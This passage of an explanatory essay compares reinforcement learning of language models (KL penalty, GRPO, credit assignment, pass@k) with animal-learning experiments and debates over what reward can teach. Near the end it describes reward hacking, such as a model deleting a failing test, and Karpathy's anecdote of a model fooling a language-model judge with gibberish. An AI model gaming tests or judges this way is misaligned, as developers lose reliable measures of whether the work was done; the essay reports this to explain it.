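Throughout training, a separate penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Its size depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Developers multiply the total by a small weight and subtract it from the reward. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), this stops a model from degenerating into gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward. The law of effect has no equivalent penalty. Thorndike's cats did not need to stay close to their untrained behavior, but a language model does, because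 nearly all its knowledge comes from the starting model.

### GRPO

PPO normally uses a critic, and for a language model the critic is itself a large network. Liu and colleagues list the costs on reasoning tasks as extra memory and computation, and unstable training on long sequences because the critic's estimates are inaccurate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets rid of the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline:

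advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones.

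| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both lead to large adjustments. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because each reward equals the mean. (The standard deviation is then also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Eight wrong answers might include seven absurd ones and one with a mistake only in the last line, and GRPO would treat them all alike.

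Such wasted groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight answers are wrong is 0.99⁸, or 92%. At a success rate of 25%, about 10% of groups are wasted, and at 50% fewer than 1% are. Developers therefore look for problems that the model gets right some of the time. Skinner's piano-playing pigeons needed to learn in small steps for the same reason, since a bird that had to play a whole tune before its first reward would never have been fed.

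### How delay affects animals

Laboratory animals often learn badly when a reward comes late. In 1948 the American psychologist Robert Grice had rats choose between a black alley and a white one to reach food. He let some rats eat at once and made others wait in a grey compartment first. The rats that ate at once learned quickly. Those that waited 5 seconds needed hundreds of trials, and some of those that waited 10 seconds never learned.

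Earlier experiments had suggested that delaying a reward did not slow learning. Theodore Perin, writing at Yale in the 1940s, recalled one study in which rats learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily when they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and another in which a five-minute wait did not slow the learning of a maze. Psychologists suspected that something in these experiments had connected the action to the later food. Gordon Barnes describes the traditional view that two events must occur close together for an animal to link them, and that a chain of intermediate events explains any apparent exceptions. For example, if a rat always waits in the same box before eating, the box comes to predict food, and getting into it becomes an immediate reward. A critic in a reinforcement learning program similarly provides immediate feedback by predicting later reward. Grice's grey compartment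 led to food after some choices and to nothing after others, so the rats could learn little from it about which alley had been correct.

Later experiments with levers confirmed that delay slows learning and suggested why. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* compared normal rats with rats that had damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The damaged rats learned as well as the normal ones when food immediately followed the lever press, but worse when it was delayed. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events, had the opposite effect. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* reported that delays impaired learning less in rats with this damage than in normal rats. A plausible explanation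 is that normal rats associate the food with their surroundings while they wait, which interferes with learning that the lever press produced it.

*Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* measured how a reward's influence on an earlier response depends on the time between them. It calculated how likely the response was to reappear in the next interval between rewards. The influence fell exponentially with time, towards a constant level. Eligibility traces also fade exponentially, so Klopf's guess about nerve cells and the computer scientists' later shortcut roughly match the pattern found in rats.

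Delaying a reward can even help learning. *Delay of reinforcement in instrumental discrimination learning of rats* (1972) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever when they heard one sound and another lever when they heard a different sound. They learned more slowly if food came late after all correct presses, or after a random half of them. But they did better if it came late for one sound and promptly for the other, presumably because the different waits helped them tell the two cases apart. Lattal (2010), in *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior*, asks whether researchers can separate the effect of delay from other changes that tend to come with it, such as changes in how rewards are spread over time.

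The most famous exception is taste aversion. In the 1960s John Garcia and other researchers found that rats avoid a flavour if they fall ill after tasting it, often after a single experience and even when the illness starts hours later. Garcia also gave rats sweet water amid flashing lights and clicks. Rats that then fell ill avoided the sweet taste afterwards, while rats that got an electric shock avoided the lights and clicks. Rats seem to have a built-in assumption about what causes illness. A learner with such an assumption can ignore almost everything else that happened in the meantime, so long delays are much less of a problem.

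### One score for tens of thousands of steps

A language model in training may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains of reasoning up to 32,000 tokens long. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour and a half.

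Agents that use tools are rewarded in the same way. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes an agent that writes out its reasoning at each turn, takes an action such as a tool call, and reads the result. The whole sequence earns a single reward of 0 or 1. Under GRPO, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out. Michie's matchbox machine had the same weakness, because every box used in a win gained extra beads, even if it had supplied a bad move.

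Discounting doesn't solve this. With a γ of 0.999, the first token of a 12,000-token answer, however important, would get less than a hundred-thousandth of the credit given to the last. Language model developers usually set γ to 1.

Delayed reward in animals is only partly comparable. A rat has to remember what it did, and the memory fades, but a computer keeps an exact record of every token, so training would work just as well if checking an answer took a week. The difficulty comes from the number of decisions that share one score, so making 30,000 decisions in a few minutes on a fast computer does not reduce it.

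Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, complained about this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, a few of which reach the right answer. Training then strengthens everything in those few, including the wrong turns. "You're sucking supervision through a straw," he said, and spreading it over the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

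Karpathy is right about any single attempt, but the errors partly cancel across a group. In the group of eight above, the two correct answers have a total advantage of 2 × 1.73 = +3.46, and the six wrong ones have a total of −3.46. If all eight open with the same line, the pushes on that line add up to zero. If both correct answers and two of the wrong ones then make the same second step, that step gets a total push of 3.46 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3. A pointless detour that appears in only one correct answer still gets +1.73, and training needs further attempts to correct that. The method eventually separates good steps from bad ones, but it takes many attempts. Karpathy doesn't want to abandon it. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he expects this kind of training to keep growing substantially.

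### How much information is in a pass or a fail

The width of Karpathy's straw can be calculated. The result of an attempt carries information only to the extent that it was uncertain beforehand. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the average information in one result is at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.1 the average is 0.47 bits. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits, because a pass provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and a failure is expected and so provides very little. A model that passes 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt, so progress is as slow near full reliability as it is at the start.

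Pretraining provides far more information than reinforcement learning, because the model receives the correct token at every position. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. Over 12,000 tokens, that is 36,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length. At a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million to 1.

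*bits per sample*, an essay on Patel's website, applies the calculation to an untrained model completing the words "The sky is". In pretraining, the model receives the next word, "blue". In reinforcement learning, it guesses a word and is told only whether the guess was right, so it may need about 100,000 guesses to produce "blue" once. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a guess provides about 0.0002 bits of information, while the correct answer provides nearly 17. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning works best when the pass rate is well above 1%, and a model must first reach that rate through pretraining. The essay gives this as the reason reinforcement learning seems mostly to bring out abilities a model already has, though whether it can also add new ones is disputed. It also explains the success of self-play this way, as in TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero. An opponent of equal strength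 keeps the pass rate near 50%, where each game provides the most information.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from a result, not measures of what it does learn. A reward with more levels can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score. The calculation also treats every bit as equally valuable. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a careless comment on a discussion board, whereas the one bit from a finished task is always about whether the task succeeded.

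*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning improves language models so quickly. A model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and often improves noticeably within ten. The essay proposes that pretraining has already brought the model close to the right behaviour, so a few well-targeted bits of information are enough to get it the rest of the way. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had no such start and needed enormous amounts of play.

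This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the arithmetic. Choosing among a thousand habits that a model already has takes only 10 bits, even though learning any one of them from nothing might take millions. Another of the essay's arguments is weaker. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than a policy gradient, and the essay takes this as proof that the number of bits can't be what matters. But the model wrote those answers itself, so they contain no new information except that they passed. Imitating only the successes also discards the failures, which GRPO uses. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether pretraining's thousands of bits per page are useful.

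### Rewarding each step

An obvious fix is to score the steps as well as the outcome, using a network called a process reward model. *TRACE* (2026) recounts one precise definition of a step's reward as the change the step makes to the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer.

Suppose a model starts a problem with a 25% chance of solving it. A good first step raises the chance to 40%, a mistake lowers it to 10%, noticing the mistake raises it to 60%, and the model then finishes correctly. The four steps earn +0.15, −0.30, +0.50 and +0.40. They add up to 0.75, the advantage of the whole answer before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but the mistake now gets a negative score. Each score is a temporal-difference error, which equals V(next) − V(now) when no reward arrives along the way and γ is 1. Here the value V is the chance of success. Sutton developed this idea with animal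 learning in mind, and researchers now apply it to language models to grade proofs.

The hard part is finding out the probabilities. Each way of doing so has its own cost:

- People can label the steps by hand, which is slow and needs experts for difficult material.
- A method called VinePPO restarts the model from points in the middle of an answer and counts how often it succeeds from there. Eight restarts at each of 20 points would mean 160 extra partial attempts for a single answer.
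- A network can learn to predict the labels or the restart results. *MileGPO* (2026) warns that such networks may get worse on material unlike their training data. In the tests that *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites, they did worse on unfamiliar material than general language models that had simply been asked to judge the steps.
- A general language model can act as the judge, with no special training. This is the cheapest to set up, and a model in training can learn to fool it.

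Karpathy told Patel that many laboratories have tried using language models as judges, and that the scores stay reliable for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps but not for hundreds. In one case he recalled, the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text and gave it full marks. Adding that string to the judge's training data as an example of a wrong answer would fix that failure but leave a practically endless number of others. Automatic checks of the final answer are crude, but they would reject a string of letters when the correct answer is a number.

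Much research has addressed this dilemma. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls step-level supervision and credit assignment the central technical problem in training them, because a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks grow longer. Many of the newest proposals try to assign credit to each step without using people, restarts or a separate judge.

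One family of methods compares steps between attempts. If several attempts at an online purchase reach the same page, GiGPO treats them as a group and compares how well each one's next action turned out. This needs no critic, but it depends on different attempts reaching identical states, which is likely in a shop with a few hundred pages and unlikely when writing an essay. MileGPO joins the visited states into a graph, looks for milestones that lead towards success and traps that lead away from it, and rechecks the milestones before giving credit for them. Both methods reuse attempts that the model has already made.

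Other methods assign credit using signals from the model itself. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blends credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, weighting the two according to how improbable the model's response was under its own policy. Those probabilities were already recorded when the model wrote the response, so using them adds negligible computation. *AttnSR* (2026) distributes rewards among steps using the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It avoids restarts and a large separate reward model, though its main version keeps PPO's critic. Neither improbability nor attention measures whether a step was right, so these methods can only estimate where credit belongs, and the final result still determines whether any is given.

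The alternative is to use a judge but limit its influence. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* uses a general-purpose model that returns probabilities instead of text to rate each step, without any further training, and adds the rating to the usual advantage. The final result still counts, so inflated ratings can't determine the training signal alone. The title overstates the evidence, since a model that trains against such a judge for long enough may still learn to exploit its errors.

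The reported gains are real but come from small trials. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* had a higher average success rate than the methods it was compared with on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shop. Its models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the inventors of a method usually choose the tests and the competitors. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) reviews a string of similar repairs and also concludes that rewarding only the outcome is too coarse for long tasks. But *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that, in practice, critics and other refinements from older reinforcement learning tend to do worse on language models than plain GRPO. Both could be true if rewarding only the outcome is good enough for a maths problem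 of 10,000 tokens but fails on a project of 10 million. Large companies have the computers to find out, but they publish little about how they train their best models.

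## How much complex behaviour reward can teach

A slow method can still learn a great deal eventually, but one version of the mismatch claim is that reward can't produce language, reasoning or other complex behaviour, however long the training lasts. In the 1950s, critics made this argument about people, and they have since applied it to machines.

### Arguments for a low ceiling

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech as instrumental conditioning, arguing that people say what has earned them a good response in similar situations. In a 1959 review, Chomsky objected that Skinner's terms had a clear meaning only in the laboratory. An experimenter with a rat, a light and a lever can name the stimulus, the response and the reward in advance. Outside the laboratory, Skinner could name them only afterwards. If a person looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner would attribute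 the remark to some subtle property of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner would then have picked a different property, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

Chomsky also noted that parents do not carefully reward grammatical sentences, yet children come to say and understand sentences they have never heard. He thought children must work out a grammar with the help of an inborn capacity for doing so. Language models also learn fluent grammar without reward, during pretraining. But they start with no grammar built in, which is evidence against the idea that learners need an inborn one. They also train on far more text than a child ever hears, so they are weak evidence about how children learn.

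Richard Loosemore applied the argument to AI in a 2016 essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He accepted that reward works in small circuits, where the reward is clear and the sequences of actions are short, but denied that it could control a whole intelligent system. His example is a student in a library who solves an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a technique from calculus. On the behaviourist account, the student once tried this by chance and enjoyed the result, and now prefers it to quintillions of other possible actions, such as driving home for a sandwich. Loosemore wrote that psychologists who tried to rescue the theory kept adding mechanisms to it, until those mechanisms accounted for all the behaviour and the reinforcement no longer mattered.

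He also claimed that the computing power needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and gave a half-joking list:

| Task | Computer needed, according to Loosemore |
|---|---|
| Balancing a stick | A hobbyist's circuit board |
| Flying a model helicopter | A PC |
| Playing Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Getting about in the world like a rat | More than all the computing power on Earth |
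| Cooking a meal | All the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies |
| Being as clever as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe |

In 2016, Loosemore thought the best reinforcement learning programs could barely do what an insect does. The lower half of his list had no measurements behind it and proved a poor forecast. In 2025, language models trained partly by reward reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader who replied to the essay had already spotted the flaw. AlphaGo did not search every possible move, because its neural network discarded nearly all of them at once, and a learner that begins with good guesses never faces the quintillions. Loosemore's complaint about added machinery has held up better, since a language model already has an enormous amount of machinery before reinforcement learning begins.

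Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that reward is limited in the complex behaviour it can teach because reinforcement learning inherited behaviourists' refusal to theorise about what went on inside an animal. An agent's parameters record which actions lead to reward, without any structured understanding of why.

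The paper's standard for such understanding is systematicity, which means, for example, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this, even if engineers can train a particular network to manage both. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that a machine built on symbols has the same problem, because a programmer can let it write "John loves Mary" and forbid the reverse. Eponon and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human ratings and prompts that ask a model to write out its steps among the patches that hide this gap. They compare these patches to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy explained why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun by adding an assumption that the rest of his theory did not require, whereas in Copernicus's system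 this follows from the arrangement of the planets.

The history of psychology supports this account better than the mathematics does. The definition of reinforcement learning allows a policy to have inner structure, and a policy can reason or plan. The criticism that a network stores only statistical regularities would also apply to networks trained by prediction, a method the paper traces to a different school of psychology. If the criticism is right, the limitation comes from neural networks in general, not from reward.

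Eponon and colleagues support their case with experiments in which models that solved competition mathematics failed on two primary-school problems chained together. They also cite the "persistent difficulty" that large models have with ARC, a series of puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. That difficulty did not persist in OpenAI's new flagship model, which scored 98.5% on the first version of ARC, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of small interactive games, in March 2026, it had found no leading model that scored above about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what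 the model keeps in view. The lower figure is the fair comparison with other companies' models, and it is still more than a hundred times the best score in March.

Defenders of the paper could reply that it is about guarantees, and that a high score doesn't show that the design guaranteed anything. But if no score, however high, can count against the paper's claim, low scores do little to support it. Astra's scores also don't show how much reward can teach, because a language model learns from pretraining too.

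### What association achieves in pigeons and crows

Some animal researchers found that association could do more than its critics had allowed, even though *Verbal Behavior* may have failed as a theory of speech. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists pigeons that learned, for food, to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, four-letter words from strings of letters that are not words, and healthy breast tissue from cancerous tissue.

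Ed Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has run many such experiments. In one that Crair describes, Wasserman showed pigeons discs covered with parallel black lines of various widths and tilts. Each disc belonged to one of several groups, which the pigeons learned through practice. Undergraduates given the same task tried to find a rule, and several failed. Most eventually succeeded, but only after they stopped looking for a rule, and they couldn't easily explain afterwards what they had learned.

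Association let pigeons learn a task that some students failed, but they learned no faster when a simple rule was available. *Categorization* describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues with similar discs. Eight pigeons learned groups that a simple rule could separate using one feature of the stripes, such as their width. Another eight learned groups that depended on width and tilt together. People learn the first kind much faster because they find the rule, but the pigeons learned both kinds at the same speed. *Categorization* treats this as a weakness in selective attention, the ability to concentrate on one feature and ignore the rest.

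Fabian Soto and Wasserman adapted Kamin's blocking experiment to find out whether pigeons learn categories from prediction errors. They first had pigeons memorise individual photographs. For example, some pictures of cars required a peck on the left and others a peck on the right, and the same went for flowers. Then they removed half the photographs, so that every remaining car went with the left and every remaining flower with the right. Pigeons that start at this stage learn what cars have in common and can sort new photographs. But those that have memorised the pictures already make few errors, so if errors drive learning, they should learn little about cars in general. *Mechanisms of object recognition* presents this work as direct evidence for error-driven learning.

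Johan Lind argues that biologists dismiss associative learning while computer scientists celebrate it, a contrast he calls the "associative learning paradox." In his models, an action that regularly leads to food gradually acquires a value of its own, and can then reward whatever action came before it. An animal can build a long chain of actions this way, much as value moved back from C to A in the temporal-difference example. Lind thinks the chimpanzees and ravens in some famous studies of planning and self-control had learned chains like these. A separate group of psychologists used a simple reinforcement learning model to reproduce the performance of crows in another study, which had ruled out simple association and credited the birds with "true statistical inference."

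A model that reproduces a crow's choices shows that association could have produced them, not that it did. The success of computers adds less to Lind's case than the paradox suggests, because a program can practise millions of times and a raven can't. Lind doesn't extend his case to people. According to Crair, he thinks that symbolic language and accumulated culture put humans in a category of their own.

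### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that all the abilities of an intelligent creature serve to maximise reward. To avoid going hungry, the squirrel in the paper's example must recognise good nuts, remember where it has hidden them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this view, an agent that kept getting better at earning one simple reward, in a world as rich as ours, would have to develop perception, social intelligence and even language.

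The mathematician Samuel Alexander replied in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* He pointed out that *Reward is enough* discusses six abilities and then concludes that reward is enough for intelligence as a whole. Newton's physics also passed many tests before experiments found phenomena it could not explain. Alexander proposed checking a seventh ability, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do it too. He asked whether any environment would reward an agent for learning how. If none would, reward would not be enough for at least one thing that people do. He took no position, but recommended the topic to sceptics as a safer example than chess or Go. It looks less safe now that language models write a good deal of machine-learning code.

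A larger gap in the argument is that a learner starting from nothing may never find an ability that would earn reward. Reward can strengthen a behaviour only after the behaviour has occurred. A learner typing at random from 26 letters and a space would need about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts to produce one particular answer of 20 characters. *Reward is enough* claims only that intelligence would "ultimately" emerge, which puts no limit on how long it would take.

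DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a way of searching ahead through possible moves, but no human games to copy. It learned by playing against itself, which provided frequent rewards from the start because even a random player wins about half its games against itself. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It kept improving for 40 days and found strategies that professional players have since adopted.

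The Go result shows that reward can teach more than insect-level behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the rest of intelligence, because Go is an unusually convenient task. The rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". This is true of the game's structure, and Michie's matchboxes learned tic tac toe from the same kind of reward. Most work has neither an equally matched opponent to practise against nor a referee who is always right.

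### What reward adds to a language model

Language models have already been pretrained when reinforcement learning begins. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, using GRPO, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its own steps and go back when something looked wrong.

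Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Sutton dismissed talk of reasoning as "marketing" in an email to Crair. The behaviour seems to have been less spontaneous than it first appeared. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies which found that pretrained models already used such strategies before any reinforcement learning. People write phrases like "wait, that can't be right" on the internet, and a model trained on enough examples will sometimes produce them too.

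In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested how much reinforcement learning had added, by giving the original and the trained models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, as expected. With many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

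| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51.3% |

Training has tripled the average score on a single attempt. It has also nearly eliminated a solution to the hard problem that the model used to find about once in 50 attempts.

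Nguyen and colleagues observed the same pattern during training. They trained small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four other problem sets. Accuracy on one attempt rose steadily, but the success rate with 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 training steps and kept falling.

They trace the loss to interference between problems. A model uses the same weights for all its skills, so an update that makes one solution more probable also changes the probabilities of solutions to other problems. As training went on, these side effects increasingly reduced the chance of correct solutions elsewhere. Most of the learning came from problems the model often solved, because they produced most of the successes. If every attempt in a group failed, the model learned nothing from that problem, and its rare correct solutions could become even less likely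 with nothing to restore them. The usual restraints, PPO's limit on step size and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, did not prevent this.

To fix this, the team trained only on problems that the model rarely got right and used a different penalty to preserve what it already knew. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success over many attempts then rose throughout training, while it declined under ordinary GRPO. The new method still uses reward, so at least part of the loss came from the choice of problems rather than a limit on what reward can teach.

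Researchers at Nvidia also blamed short training. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts they allowed. The original model may still have had a tiny chance of solving them, since repeated failure cannot rule that out. But a model that gives every token some probability has some chance of producing almost any behaviour, so if a tiny chance counts as an ability, the model had almost every ability before this training.

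Pass@k also overstates the original model's ability in some tests. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue's team inspected some of the written solutions and found sound reasoning in most, so guessing can't account for the whole effect. Pass@k is also a poor guide to practical use, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 256 attempts is right.

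On long tasks, making each step more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, and has only a 0.02% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the whole task 36% of the time, without having learned any new steps. The finding that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills is therefore compatible with large gains in what models can do, provided that they learned the steps in pretraining.

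### Animals and ghosts

Sutton thinks that pretraining is the wrong place to begin. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel suggested that human text could give a model reasonable first guesses to improve through experience. Sutton disagreed, saying that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also argued that a first guess is useful only if there is a truth for it to approximate, and that a language model has no goal that would make its output right or wrong.

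Patel replied that models trained to solve olympiad problems do seem to have a goal. Sutton agreed that they have one in mathematics, because they have to find a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to calculation than to learning about the physical world. This is a considerable concession, because a model rewarded for passing tests or finishing tasks has the standard of right and wrong that Sutton says is missing, at least for those tasks.

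His other objection is that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour. "Squirrels don't go to school," he told Patel. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a "small veneer". Patel countered with seal hunting in the Arctic, an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, and nobody could work all that out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with the account but thought copying was a small addition to trial and error. The disagreement about language models depends heavily on whether that addition is small, because text is the main record of what earlier generations worked out, and pretraining is a way of copying it.

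Karpathy answered Sutton in *Animals vs Ghosts* with the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within an hour or so of birth. It could not do this if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained policy does. Evolution has already built much of the behaviour into its brain, and Karpathy thinks that a lot of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. Developers can't rerun evolution on a computer, so they pretrain systems on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get a system to the point where rewards can improve it. The resulting system imitates human documents and never had a body or a childhood, so he compares it to a ghost rather than an animal.

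In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on Universe, a project in which agents tried to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that agents pressing keys at random found rewards so rarely that they learned almost nothing. Agents now learn to operate computers, but they start as language models that can already read the page.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution is loose. Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning more than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. Pretraining gives a model both knowledge and methods for solving problems, and he suspects that the knowledge sometimes hurts because models rely on it too much in unfamiliar situations. In both accounts, though, the learner starts with something built in. If squirrels also inherit much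 of what they need, we would have to understand a squirrel's evolution as well as its rewards to explain its behaviour, and squirrels are poor evidence that reward alone is enough.

Present systems don't fully support either side of the original argument. Loosemore and Chomsky's followers said that reward would not get far by itself, and outside games and simulations it hasn't produced anything like general intelligence from a random start. Supporters of reward said that it could produce complex behaviour, and it has trained models to often solve hard problems that they rarely solved before. This training works because human text supplies behaviour worth rewarding, but according to the strict form of *Reward is enough*, that kind of help should be unnecessary.

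In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build in human knowledge, do well for a while, and then lose to methods that rely on more computation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models a good example of this because they use huge amounts of computation, but also a bad one because they depend on the internet, which is finite and will eventually hold them back. He adds that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, and that the trouble comes when people grow attached to the knowledge and neglect the learning. His favourite evidence is that DeepMind's programs played better Go once they stopped studying human games. It is hard to tell whether this carries over to language models, because nobody has found an equivalent of self-play that would let a model learn to write software from random keystrokes.

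## When the reward measures the wrong thing

A reward for winning at Go measures exactly what the designers want, because winning is the purpose of the game. Most other rewards are stand-ins for the real goal. Developers who want working software reward programs that pass tests, and developers who want helpful answers reward answers that a reward model scores highly. A system can then learn to earn the reward without doing the job, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. This is called reward hacking, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

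Of three famous sets of animal experiments that look like early cases of reward hacking, only the one in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains comes close to it. Each set went wrong for a different reason.

### Superstition, instinct and brain stimulation

In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, one kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner thought that whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived, the food made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feed.

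John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and kept a much closer record of what the birds did at each point in the interval. Activities such as turning came mostly early in the interval. As the next feed approached, nearly all the birds pecked, even those that in the first sessions had usually been doing something else when food arrived. If accidents of timing had shaped their habits, different birds should have been doing different things at that moment. Pecking is how pigeons eat, so the birds were probably anticipating food, much as Pavlov's dogs did.

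Even on Skinner's reading, the pigeons' rituals resemble faulty credit assignment rather than reward hacking. A reward hack produces the reward, whereas the food would have come without the ritual. A similar fault occurs when GRPO strengthens a pointless detour in a correct answer along with the useful steps.

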